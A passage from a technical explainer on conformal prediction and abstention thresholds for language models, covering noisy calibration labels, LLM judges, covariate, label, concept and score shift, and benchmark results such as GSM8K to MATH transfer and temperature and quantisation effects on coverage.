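which is higher than r as long as most answers are right. *SCOPE* (2026) tested this with language models as judges, which compare two responses and abstain when unsure. The experiment reversed up to 20% of the human preferences in the calibration set and kept the test set clean. With a budget of 0.10, the true error rate stayed below the budget at every noise level and fell as the noise increased. At 20%, many of the systems gave almost no verdicts. The formula accounts for this, because with ε = 0.20 even a perfect judge has a marked error rate of 20%, which is twice the budget.

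*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) proves that, in several settings, candidate sets keep their coverage of the true answer when the calibration grades are noisy, though an adversary could design noise that breaks it. When noise replaces a correct answer with a random one, the recorded score tends to be too low, so the threshold drops and the sets grow. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the same unnecessary growth in methods that keep updating their threshold.

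Operators who know the noise level can correct for it. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) sets out the simplest case, in which each recorded answer has a probability β of having been replaced by one drawn at random from all k options. At any threshold,

coverage of recorded answers = (1−β) · coverage of true answers + β · (average set size)/k.

With four options, β = 0.10 and sets that contain 1.6 options on average, true coverage of 0.90 appears in the noisy data as 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85. Operators should therefore choose the threshold that gives 0.85 coverage on the noisy data, because requiring 0.90 produces larger sets than they need. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) extends this to other known patterns of noise. It also finds that the extra margin for small samples is very conservative,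 since the corrected methods reached the required coverage without it.

These corrections assume that, given the true answer, the noise doesn't depend on the question. This assumption is doubtful when the answers being graded come from a language model. A judge model may share the misconceptions of the model it grades, and it will then accept confident wrong answers based on them. If such answers make up 12% of traffic and the judge accepts them all, a system with a marked confident-error rate of 0.10 has a true rate of 0.22. Random flips would have raised the marked rate, which would have alerted the operators, but these mistakes lower it.

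Measured agreement between model judges and people can be high. Moon checked 240 randomly chosen short answers against labels that human and model raters had assigned without knowing the grader's verdict. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with the labels on 97.1% of answers, a second language model on 95.4%, and a text-matching program on 83.8%. Replacing the Qwen model with the text-matching program as grader changed the results of two of the study's main hypothesis tests. Even 97% agreement leaves mistakes on 3% of answers. That is tolerable with an error budget of 0.10, but with a budget of 0.03 the grader's mistakes could be as common as the errors the system is supposed to limit.

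The grader must also see the same text as the user. Emmenegger and colleagues point out that the last step of claim filtering, which merges the surviving claims back into running text, can introduce new false claims that the grades from the calibration set do not cover.

One response is to guarantee the judge's error rate as well. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) calibrates a model judge against human labels so that, with high probability, the error rate among the verdicts it gives stays below a chosen limit. When the judge's confidence is low, it searches the web for evidence, and if its confidence stays low, it passes the case to a person. The two limits can be added. Suppose at most 10% of prompts receive a confident answer that the judge would mark wrong, and the judge gives a wrong verdict on at most 5% of prompts. A confident wrong answer is either marked wrong or misjudged, so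 the true confident-error rate is at most 15%. This holds even if all the judge's mistakes fall on confident answers, provided the human labels are right and come from the same kind of prompts.

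## When new prompts come from a different distribution

The prompts that operators grade for calibration may differ from the ones users send later. The calibration set may date from before a product launch, come from another country or consist of exam questions. If the new prompts follow a different distribution, the exchangeability argument no longer applies, and the error rate at the old threshold can be above or below the budget. How far it moves, and whether operators can correct it without grading new answers, depends on what has changed.

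### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write X for a prompt and Y for its correct answer. Their joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

and each type of shift changes one of these factors.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. Users ask about different things, but each prompt keeps its correct answer, and the model is as likely as before to get it wrong. In the earlier tax example, the system gave confident wrong answers to 5% of general prompts and 55% of tax prompts. With 10% tax prompts, the overall rate was 0.10. If tax prompts rise to 30% of traffic in the filing season, the same threshold gives

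0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.20,

which is twice the budget. If they fall to 2%, the rate is 0.06, and the system abstains more than it needs to.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. It suits tasks with a fixed list of answers. Suppose a system sorts customer messages into billing, delivery and fraud, and confidently mislabels 4% of billing and delivery messages and 40% of fraud reports. When 5% of messages are fraud reports, the confident-error rate is 5.8%. If a wave of fraud raises the share of fraud reports to 25%, the rate rises to 13%, even though the fraud reports are worded the same way as before.

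Label shift also changes the likely meaning of an ambiguous message. Suppose 10% of fraud reports and 2% of other messages consist of the sentence "I don't recognise this payment." Such a message has a 21% chance of being a fraud report before the wave and a 63% chance during it. A correction designed for covariate shift would be wrong here because P(Y | X) has changed.

Under concept shift, P(Y | X) changes even if users ask the same questions. For example, after a government raises its top rate of income tax, "What is the top rate of income tax?" has a different correct answer, but the model still gives the old one with the same confidence. If such questions make up 7% of all prompts and the system used to answer them correctly, a threshold with a confident-error rate of 0.10 now has a rate of 0.17, even though the prompts, answers and scores all look the same as before.

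Real changes often combine these types. A new tax law makes some old answers wrong and also leads more people to ask about tax. All three definitions take the model and its confidence score as fixed. (If the operators change either of those, scores can move even for the same prompts, which is the subject of the next section.)

### A bound on lost coverage

Barber and colleagues bound how much a shift of any type can weaken the guarantee. Their bound uses the total variation distance, d_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the only change is that the share of tax prompts rises from 10% to 30%, the distance is 0.20.

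Let Z be the sequence of calibration prompts followed by the new prompt, each paired with its correct answer. Let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new prompt and the i-th calibration prompt have traded places. The operators may give each calibration prompt a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, provided they fix the weights in advance. Coverage then falls below its target by at most

Σ wᵢ · d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

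Ordinary split conformal prediction gives every prompt a weight of 1, so the bound is roughly the average distance. If the data are exchangeable, swapping two prompts doesn't change the joint distribution of the data, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights.

For independent prompts, Barber and colleagues show that d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the i-th calibration prompt and the new prompt. With 199 calibration prompts and d = 0.05 for each, 2d − d² is 0.0975, and the bound on the coverage loss is 199 × 0.0975 / 200 = 0.097. A system with a coverage target of 0.90 then has coverage of at least 0.803. With d = 0.20, as in the tax example, the bound is 0.358, and coverage could be as low as 0.542.

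This is more pessimistic than necessary when all the calibration prompts come from one source and the new prompt is independent of them. At any given threshold, whether the candidate set misses the correct answer depends only on the new prompt, so the probability of a miss can change by at most d. Coverage is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. By the same reasoning, the confident-error rate in the tax example is at most 0.30 after the change, and the actual rate is 0.20.

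The general bound is more useful when the calibration prompts come from different periods. Suppose 100 of the 199 are old, with d = 0.30, and 99 are recent, with d = 0.02. With equal weights, the bound is 0.275. If the operators give each old prompt a weight of 0.1, the bound drops to 0.082. The threshold then depends mostly on 99 prompts, so it varies more from one calibration to the next. Barber and colleagues tested their weighted method on records of electricity use in Australia. Over a long stretch, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90%, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to it.

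In practice, the distances are unknown because they concern prompts paired with correct answers, and the operators have no correct answers for the new prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* and add that the weights are still chosen by rules of thumb.

Ungraded prompts can show that a distance is large but not that it is small. If a classifier can identify the source of 95% of the prompts in an equal mix of old and new ones, d is at least 0.90. The general bound is then above 0.98, which allows coverage to fall to zero. A classifier could probably reach that accuracy for most pairs of benchmarks. Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper version that compares only the scores, which may be similar even when the texts are easy to tell apart. But it requires the scores of the correct answers to new prompts,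 so someone has to find those answers first. Operators with enough of these answers to estimate the distance could instead use them to choose a new threshold.

### Thresholds moved between GSM8K and MATH

Experiments have measured how much error rates change in particular cases. Gu and colleagues chose thresholds on 200 prompts from one mathematics benchmark and applied them to the whole of another, using GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems). They did this in both directions for three small models and averaged the results over 20 random calibration sets. The accuracy column shows the share of right answers when the model never abstains, first on the calibration benchmark and then on the other.

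| Model | Calibration → test | Accuracy | Confident errors, 5% budget | Answered, 5% budget | Confident errors, 10% budget | Answered, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 73% → 72% | 4.3% | 61.2% | 7.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 71% → 74% | 5.9% | 66.0% | 14.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 87% → 62% | 15.0% | 65.6% | 26.1% | 85.7% |
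| DeepSeek 1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 62% → 87% | 0.8% | 36.1% | 2.1% | 64.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 91% → 59% | 34.1% | 89.5% | 40.9% | 99.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 59% → 91% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 9.0% |

Gemma had the worst result. With a threshold set on GSM8K for a 5% budget, it gave confident wrong answers to 34.1% of MATH problems, almost seven times the budget, and 38% of the answers it gave were wrong. With a 10% budget, it answered 99.4% of the problems with an accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 58.7% when it answered all of them. Gemma gets only about 9% of GSM8K wrong, so it can answer nearly every GSM8K question and stay within a 10% budget. The resulting threshold was so low that it filtered out very few wrong answers on MATH.

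In the opposite direction, the system stayed within budget but answered far fewer questions than it could have. With a 5% budget, DeepSeek answered 36% of GSM8K when calibrated on MATH, compared with 80% when calibrated on GSM8K itself. Gemma answered nothing at 5%, but it also abstains on all of MATH at that budget, so the change of benchmark was not the cause.

At 10%, thresholds from MATH let Gemma answer about 26% of other MATH problems but only 9% of GSM8K problems, although it is right far more often on GSM8K. A model can therefore be more accurate on a new set of prompts and still reach the highest confidence scores less often.

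### Difficulty and score behaviour

Gu and colleagues use the product from the previous section, (1 − p) · S_err, to split the change in the confident-error rate into two factors:

target rate / source rate = [(1 − p_target) / (1 − p_source)] × [S_err,target / S_err,source].

The first factor measures how much more often the model is wrong on the new prompts. The second measures how much more often its wrong answers clear the threshold. The factors do not always multiply exactly because the table gives averages over the 20 calibration sets.

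| Model | Calibration → test | Difficulty | Score, 5% budget | Product, 5% budget | Score, 10% budget | Product, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 1.07 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.89 | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.65 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 2.93 | 1.14 | 3.33 | 0.94 | 2.76 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
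| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 4.58 | 1.70 | 7.58 | 1.06 | 4.81 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.23 | – | – | 0.04 | 0.01 |

When DeepSeek and Gemma moved from GSM8K to MATH, difficulty accounted for most of the excess. At 5%, Gemma was wrong 4.58 times as often on MATH, and its wrong answers were 1.70 times as likely to clear the threshold. This second ratio, the score factor, depends on the threshold as well as the prompts. At 10%, Gemma's threshold was so low that nearly all wrong answers cleared it on both benchmarks, so the score factor could not be much above 1.

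Qwen3-1.7B exceeded the error budget on GSM8K even though it was slightly more accurate there than on MATH. At the 10% budget, its wrong answers were 1.65 times as likely to clear the threshold on GSM8K as on MATH, which outweighed the gain in accuracy. Operators who checked only that the new prompts were no harder would have missed this.

However, Qwen's results are weak evidence about mathematics. Its accuracy looks similar on the two benchmarks only because the stray marker spoiled the grading on GSM8K. With the marker removed, the weighted vote is 89% accurate on GSM8K and 76% accurate on MATH. Many of the confident "errors" on GSM8K were therefore probably correct answers on which the chains of reasoning agreed.

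Operators can use the two factors to explain a failure afterward but not to predict one, because calculating either factor requires grades from the new source.

### Grading a few prompts from the new source

Operators can use some of those grades to choose a new threshold. Gu and colleagues did this with 25, 50 or 100 graded prompts from the target benchmark and a 10% budget. The table shows the confident-error rate, with the answer rate in brackets.

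| Model | Calibration → test | Old threshold | 25 prompts | 50 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K → MATH | 7.3% | 5.4% (62%) | 8.9% (72%) | 8.4% (72%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH → GSM8K | 14.0% | 8.5% (68%) | 10.8% (76%) | 10.4% (76%) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | GSM8K → MATH | 26.1% | 8.4% (41%) | 11.6% (55%) | 11.3% (55%) |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | MATH → GSM8K | 2.1% | 6.6% (86%) | 7.9% (90%) | 8.7% (93%) |
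| Gemma-4-E4B | GSM8K → MATH | 40.9% | 6.1% (19%) | 6.0% (19%) | 7.0% (22%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH → GSM8K | 0.1% | 6.4% (91%) | 7.5% (95%) | 8.4% (98%) |

Just 25 prompts brought the average error rate within budget in every case. They also helped the systems that had been too cautious, raising Gemma's answer rate on GSM8K from 9% to 91%.

Rounding explains why 25 prompts controlled errors better than 50 or 100. With 25 prompts, the rule allows one error, because (1 + 1)/26 is 7.7% and a second error would raise this to 11.5%. The expected error rate is therefore at most 7.7%. This limit is 9.8% with 50 prompts and 9.9% with 100, so chance can more easily push an average over 10%. The 11.6% for DeepSeek is about two standard errors too high, which is not unusual for the worst of 18 results.

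An operator who recalibrates once cannot rely on these averages, because one in twenty recalibrations with 25 graded prompts leaves the true error rate above 17.6%. Grading 25 prompts is enough to correct an error rate of 41%, but not enough to give 95% assurance that the new rate is below 10%.

Recalibration works for all three types of shift because the new grades reflect both the current prompts and the current correct answers. The graded prompts must be exchangeable with the ones that follow, so the operators have to draw them at random from the new source. They also have to recalibrate when the source changes again.

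### Abstention under nine shifts

Some thresholds transfer well without new grades. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this on models that choose an answer from a list, such as the topic of a news story. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks. The confidence score was the output of a small error predictor trained on signals such as the top option's probability, its lead over the next option and the number of options. They used learn-then-test to choose a threshold with 90% assurance that at most 10% of the answers given were wrong. The calibration data came from the four tasks and two extra ones that stood in for unknown shifts.

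The researchers applied the threshold to nine kinds of new prompts. The table gives the answer rate and the selective error rate for one of three training runs.

| New prompts | Qwen3-0.6B: answered | Wrong among answers | Qwen3-4B: answered | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking messages, 77 options | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| MMLU exam questions | 18.2% | 27.3% | 66.5% | 16.0% |
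| News topics, most common 10 times the rarest | 87.3% | 5.4% | 93.2% | 6.1% |
| News topics, most common 100 times the rarest | 89.0% | 7.1% | 93.5% | 8.6% |
| Requests, half of them matching no listed intent | 14.0% | 7.2% | 0% | – |
| Options in a different order | 61.4% | 9.7% | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| Options reworded | 63.4% | 10.3% | 90.5% | 7.2% |
| Near-copy of an option added | 53.4% | 6.5% | 80.3% | 3.8% |

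The thresholds transferred well to the news stories, an example of label shift. This is a favourable case, though, because news topics were among the calibration tasks and both models classify them with about 90% accuracy, so little abstention was needed. The thresholds also worked well for the larger model when the options changed, but rewording the options pushed the smaller model's rate just over the limit.

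The models were inaccurate on the banking messages and tweets, but the system abstained on all of them, so it gave no wrong answers. MMLU was more dangerous because the models answered many of its questions wrongly with high confidence. Those questions look much like the school science questions in the calibration set. An obvious shift can therefore be safer than one where the prompts still look familiar, provided the confidence score responds to what has changed.

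The choice of score mattered, especially for the smaller model. Across the nine shifts and three training runs, that model exceeded the 10% limit in 5 of 27 tests with the learned score. It exceeded the limit in 15 when the score was the highest option probability and thresholds were chosen by the same method. The larger model exceeded the limit in 3 tests with the learned score and 5 with the highest option probability. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the highest probability does not suit tasks with very different numbers of options. The training runs were tested on the same questions, so the 27 tests provide less evidence than 27 independent ones would.

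Setting separate thresholds on the four original tasks and on the two stand-in tasks, then using the stricter one everywhere, reduced the violations further. With this rule, a version of the learned score with additional signals exceeded the limit in 3 tests for the smaller model and 2 for the larger, compared with 4 and 6 for Saeed and colleagues' full system. On the larger model, the rule reduced the share of prompts answered by 7.4 percentage points. Saeed and colleagues found the rule while analysing the results and say it still needs to be confirmed. The rule is sound in principle because a threshold that meets the limit on each of two sources also meets it on any mixture of them, but it gives no guarantee for other sources.

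At a stricter limit of 5%, the full system had no violations, but it answered none of the shifted prompts with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger.

Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score, the smaller model answered 64% of these questions, compared with 59% of ordinary ones, and the larger model answered 83%, compared with 89%. Removing the correct option therefore hardly changed how often the models answered.

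### Confidence in new languages and subjects

Shift can also damage the relation between confidence and correctness that a threshold relies on. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) measures this relation with expected calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Its method needs no graded answers. It samples two responses to each calibration prompt, checks whether they agree, and learns to predict agreement as a substitute for correctness. One version adjusts the model's token probabilities to match the agreement rate. Another first trains a new score on the model's internal state.

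They tested transfer between two mathematics benchmarks, among three sets of general questions, and between groups of languages, such as Romance and non-Romance. The table gives the average calibration error in percentage points.

| Confidence score | Mathematics, same source | Mathematics, new source | General questions, same source | General questions, new source | New languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
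| Raw token probability | 10.2 | 10.1 | 29.3 | 29.0 | 13.5 |
| Adjusted token probability | 4.5 | 14.0 | 9.4 | 18.0 | 8.1 |
| Learned score, adjusted | 4.6 | 9.5 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 7.6 |

Adjusting the token probabilities more than halved the error on prompts from the same source, but on mathematics from a new source the adjusted probabilities were worse than the raw ones. Zollo and colleagues conclude that the relation between token probability and agreement seems to differ between datasets, so a correction learned on one can be wrong on another. The learned score was more robust, but its calibration error still doubled on mathematics. Changing the language did less harm, and both adjusted scores remained clearly better than the raw probabilities.

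These figures do not directly give the rate of confident errors. A calibration error of 14 points can come from underconfidence or overconfidence, and it is an average over all answers, while a threshold's reliability depends on the errors among answers above it.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

If only the mix of prompts has changed, operators can correct for it without new grades. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced weighted conformal prediction, which counts a calibration prompt more heavily if prompts like it have become more common. It relies on the density ratio

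r(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

the probability of a prompt in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. For a candidate set, the steps are as follows.

1. Score the correct answer to each calibration prompt, as in the ordinary method.
2. Find the ratio rᵢ for each calibration prompt and the ratio r_x for the new one.
3. Give each calibration score the share rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_n + r_x).
4. The new prompt's share is r_x divided by the same total. Its correct answer has an unknown score, so place this share below all the others.
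5. Take as the threshold the highest calibration score for which the shares below it add up to at most α.
6. Return every candidate that reaches the threshold.

When the distribution of prompts has not changed, every ratio is 1 and every share is 1/200. The new prompt and the 19 lowest scores have a total share of 0.10, so the threshold is the 20th lowest score, as before.

The proof adapts the one for exchangeable prompts, in which each of the 200 scores was equally likely to belong to the new prompt. Under covariate shift, a prompt three times as common in the new traffic as in the old is three times as likely to be the new one as a prompt equally common in both. The shares in steps 3 and 4 are these probabilities.

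The same reasoning gives a limit on confident errors, with weights in place of the counts in the ordinary rule:

(sum of rᵢ over the confident errors + r_x) / (sum of all rᵢ + r_x) ≤ 0.10.

In the tax example, the share of tax prompts rises from 10% to 30%, so their ratio is 3. The ratio for general prompts is 0.70/0.90, or 0.78. Suppose the calibration set has 20 tax prompts and 179 general ones, and that 11 of the 19 confident errors at the old threshold were on tax prompts. For a new tax prompt, the left side is then

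(11 × 3 + 8 × 0.78 + 3) / (20 × 3 + 179 × 0.78 + 3) = 0.21,

more than twice the budget. The operators have to raise the threshold until, for example, only five tax errors and two general ones remain, which brings the figure down to 0.097. None of this requires a grade from the new traffic.

The correction makes the calibration set less informative because 20 tax prompts now determine much of the result. The 199 prompts are about as informative as 138 equally weighted ones, by a common rule of thumb that divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights.

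Label shift has a similar correction, which Barber and colleagues attribute to Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas (2021). It weights calibration cases by how much more common their correct answer has become. The operators can estimate that change from the model's predictions. Suppose the fraud classifier labels 50% of fraud reports and 2% of other messages as fraud. If 14% of new messages receive that label, fraud reports make up (0.14 − 0.02)/(0.50 − 0.02), or 25%, of the new messages. The correction works for a short list of categories but not for free-text answers, most of which occur only once.

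### Estimating the ratio from text

The tax example assumes that operators know the ratio for every prompt, but they usually have to estimate it. Lin and colleagues describe the standard approach, which is to train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. With equal numbers of each in the training data, the estimated ratio is the probability that the prompt is new divided by the probability that it is old. A prompt with a 75% probability of being new has an estimated ratio of 3.

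Lin and colleagues consider this infeasible for language-model prompts. There are so many possible texts that the classifier cannot estimate the ratios reliably. The ratios can also be extremely uneven. With 199 calibration prompts whose ratios add up to about 199, a new prompt with a ratio above 22 has more than 10% of the total weight. The prediction set must then contain every possible answer or, under the error rule, the system must abstain. If the calibration set contains nothing like the new prompts, as with GSM8K and MATH, there are no relevant grades to weight.

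Barber and colleagues point out that when the ratio is estimated, this weighted method has no coverage guarantee even if the data turn out to be exchangeable. Weights fixed in advance preserve the guarantee in that case.

Lin and colleagues adapt the method to language models in three ways.

1. They convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
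2. They train the classifier on the embeddings of the calibration prompts and of a batch of ungraded new prompts, and use it to estimate the ratios.
3. They replace the new prompt's own weight with a fixed number λ, by default the largest weight in the calibration set.

The last change prevents an unusual prompt from forcing the system to return every answer. It also gives all new prompts the same threshold, so the operators calculate it only once. If there is no shift, all weights are 1 and the method matches ordinary split conformal prediction. This change matters most for prompts least like the calibration set. If a new prompt has a true ratio of 25 and λ is 3, the method gives it much less weight than the original proof requires. Lin and colleagues prove a bound on coverage for the modified method instead of the original guarantee.

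On MMLU, they report more reliable coverage than with the standard method, especially under large shifts, without much larger sets. This evidence applies to multiple-choice questions, where the system can list every possible answer, and not to free text.

The method also assumes that prompts with similar embeddings have similar chances of error. The earlier example of parking fines casts doubt on this, because questions about two towns would have nearly the same embedding even if the model knew the rules of only one. Results from Saeed and colleagues support this doubt. They predicted errors using only each new input's distance from the calibration data in the model's internal representation. Their predictor ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one 54% of the time for the smaller model and 50% for the larger, where guessing would give 50%. This shows that distance alone is a poor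 predictor of whether an answer is wrong, but it does not rule out weighting by similarity, which compares groups of prompts instead of predicting single errors.

### When the correct answers have changed

Reweighting prompts cannot repair concept shift. Suppose users ask the same questions in two situations. In the first, the top rate of income tax is the same as when the calibration answers were graded. In the second, the government has just changed it. The prompts, the model's answers and the scores are identical in both, so any method that uses only these and the old grades chooses the same threshold. In the earlier example, that threshold has a confident-error rate of 0.10 in the first situation and 0.17 in the second. Giving tax questions more weight does not help, because their old grades still count the outdated answer as right.

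If the operators know which facts have changed, they can regrade the affected answers and keep the same prompts and scores, which remain valid. Suppose 14 of the 199 calibration prompts had a confident answer that used to be right and is now wrong. The number of confident errors at the old threshold rises from 19 to 33, and the rule gives (33 + 1)/200 = 0.17. The operators can then raise the threshold until the figure is back within the budget. But since the model gives the outdated answers with high confidence, a threshold high enough to exclude them may exclude most right answers too. It may be better to have the model abstain on these questions or to give it a source with the current rate.

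If the operators don't know what has changed, they need grades for current prompts. They can draw a new sample and recalibrate, as Gu and colleagues did, or give recent grades more weight, as Barber and colleagues propose. Weighting by date helps only if some grades come from after the change. When grades keep arriving, the operators can also adjust the threshold continuously, though this requires a different kind of guarantee.

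## When the prompts stay the same but the system changes

Halving every confidence score does no harm if the operators do it before they choose the threshold, as the first section showed. If they do it afterwards, no score can be above 0.5, so a system with a threshold of 0.57 stops answering. This is score shift, in which the confidence scores change but the prompts and their correct answers do not. Covariate, label and concept shift do not describe it, because they all involve changes in the prompts or their correct answers.

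Routine changes to a system can also alter the scores, in less obvious ways than deliberately halving them. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) gives two examples. Operators compress a model to save memory or serve more users, and the sampling temperature changes with system defaults, company policy or user settings. In both cases the trained model is the same, but it assigns different probabilities to the same answers.

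The exchangeability argument fails because the 199 calibration scores come from one mechanism and the new score from another. Exchangeable scores must all have the same distribution, and these do not. If t is the old threshold and S₁ the score that the changed system gives to the correct answer, the new coverage is

P(S₁ ≥ t),

which is the new score distribution evaluated at the old threshold. Coverage falls by the share of correct answers that drop below t, minus the share that rise above it. Suppose a candidate set used to contain the correct answer to 180 of 200 questions. After a change, 30 of those answers fall below the threshold and 6 others rise above it. Coverage is then 156/200, or 0.78.

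Nothing in the theory limits how far coverage can fall. In an extreme case from Doula and Mühlhäuser's proof, every correct answer has the best possible score during calibration and the worst possible score afterwards, so coverage falls to zero. Score shift can also raise coverage, in which case the sets are larger than they need to be.

### How temperature moves a correct answer

The model computes a number ℓ for each option, called a logit, and the software uses the temperature T to convert the logits into probabilities:

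p(k) = exp(ℓ_k / T) / Σ exp(ℓ_j / T).

A temperature below 1 makes high probabilities higher and low ones lower, while a temperature above 1 brings them closer together. The order of the options stays the same, so a model that always picks its top option gives the same answer at every temperature.

Suppose there are two questions with four options each. On the hard question, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the correct option is the one with 0.25. On the easy question, the correct option has probability 0.90 and the others have 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

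| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard question, top option (wrong) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Hard question, correct option | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Easy question, correct option | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Suppose the operators calibrated at T = 1 on questions like the hard one and obtained a threshold of 0.20. The candidate set then includes the correct option. If someone lowers the temperature to 0.5, the probability of that option falls to 0.14, and the set contains only the top option, which is wrong.

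On easy questions, raising the temperature can leave the prediction set empty. Suppose the operators calibrated at T = 0.5 and obtained a threshold of 0.95. At that temperature the correct option has a probability of 0.99 and enters the set. At T = 1 its probability is only 0.90, below the threshold, and every other option is far lower, so none enters the set.

Whether raising or lowering the temperature is dangerous therefore depends on the correct answers that score near the threshold. For 90% coverage, the threshold is set so that about a tenth of correct answers score below it. If the model gets well over a tenth of the questions wrong, the correct answers near the threshold are mostly ones it did not rank first, and lowering the temperature reduces their scores. If the model is nearly always right, most of them are answers it ranked first with moderate confidence, and raising the temperature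 reduces their scores.

For a system that gives one answer or abstains, the risk comes from lowering the temperature, which raises the probability of every top option, including the wrong ones. With a threshold of 0.70, the system would abstain on the hard question at T = 1 but give the wrong answer at T = 0.5. Suppose a similar change raises all the scores in the running example, so that an answer that scored 0.40 now scores 0.57. If the threshold stays at 0.57, the system would answer 168 of the 199 calibration prompts instead of 138. It would get 33 wrong instead of 19, a confident-error rate of 16.6%.

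### Twelve settings, eight models

Doula and Mühlhäuser measured the effect on candidate sets for eight open-weight models with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters. They used 12 settings, combining four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2) with three levels of quantisation (model weights stored in 16, 8 or 4 bits). For each pair of settings, they chose a threshold for 90% coverage under one and measured coverage under the other.

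The four benchmarks were MMLU-Pro (exam questions, most with ten options), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), DBPedia-14 (sorting texts into 14 categories) and MobileActions (choosing the right function on a phone). The table shows coverage averaged over the eight models when the deployed system used 4-bit weights and a temperature of 0.5. The middle column averages over the 11 other calibration settings, and the last column averages each model's worst result among those 11.

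| Benchmark | Same setting | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

The drop on MMLU-Pro is far too large to be due to chance. With thresholds set on 2,500 calibration questions, true coverage varies by only about 0.6 percentage points from one calibration to the next. The candidate sets also shrank, from an average of 7.1 options to 4.0. Operators who looked only at set size might have mistaken this for an improvement.

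MMLU-Pro is very hard for models of this size, which need 7.1 options to reach 90% coverage. The correct answer is often far down the ranking, where a low temperature reduces its probability most. The problem was smaller at higher temperatures. With 4-bit weights, coverage under mismatched thresholds averaged 0.842 across all four deployment temperatures, which implies about 0.91 for the three higher ones. Even at those temperatures, the worst calibration setting gave only about 0.79.

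The results on DBPedia-14 differed more between models. Under the setting in the table, average mismatched coverage ranged from 0.795 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.946 for Qwen2.5-7B, two models from the same family. But the larger model failed at higher temperatures. With 4-bit weights, its coverage under the worst calibration setting averaged 0.220 over all four temperatures. It was 0.881 at a temperature of 0.5, so it must have been close to zero at the other three.

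This matches the easy question in the example. The model's candidate sets contained fewer than one category on average and still included the right one 90% of the time, so its top category is nearly always right. A threshold chosen at a low temperature is therefore probably so high that no category reaches it at a higher temperature. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no theory of when a change will raise or lower coverage, and they found no consistent ranking of settings from safe to unsafe. The explanation based on question difficulty fits the figures above, but their audit did not test it.

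The effect of quantisation is harder to isolate. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over the three precisions at a temperature of 0.5, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.648, almost the same as with 4-bit weights alone. They conclude that changing either temperature or quantisation is enough to cause undercoverage. However, the calibration settings in this average also differ from the deployed one in temperature, which could account for most of the loss. The evidence is clearer for one model, Qwen2.5-3B, on DBPedia-14. Its mismatched coverage was 0.795 with 4-bit weights and about 0.89 with the other two precisions, over nearly the same range of calibration settings.

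A different score does not solve the problem. Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried a method that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold. It produces larger sets, so coverage starts higher, but on CommonsenseQA the coverage of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still fell from 0.980 to 0.830.

### Running the calibration prompts again

Score shift is usually cheaper to repair than a change in the prompts, because the operators already have suitable prompts with correct answers. They can run the same 199 prompts through the changed system and choose a new threshold. For multiple-choice questions this requires no new grading, and for free text someone has to grade only the answers that have changed. (The operators must not have picked the new setting because it did well on these prompts.)

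Salem and colleagues recalibrated three models at each precision on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with a limit of 0.10 on the selective error rate. The table compares the results for 16-bit and 4-bit weights.

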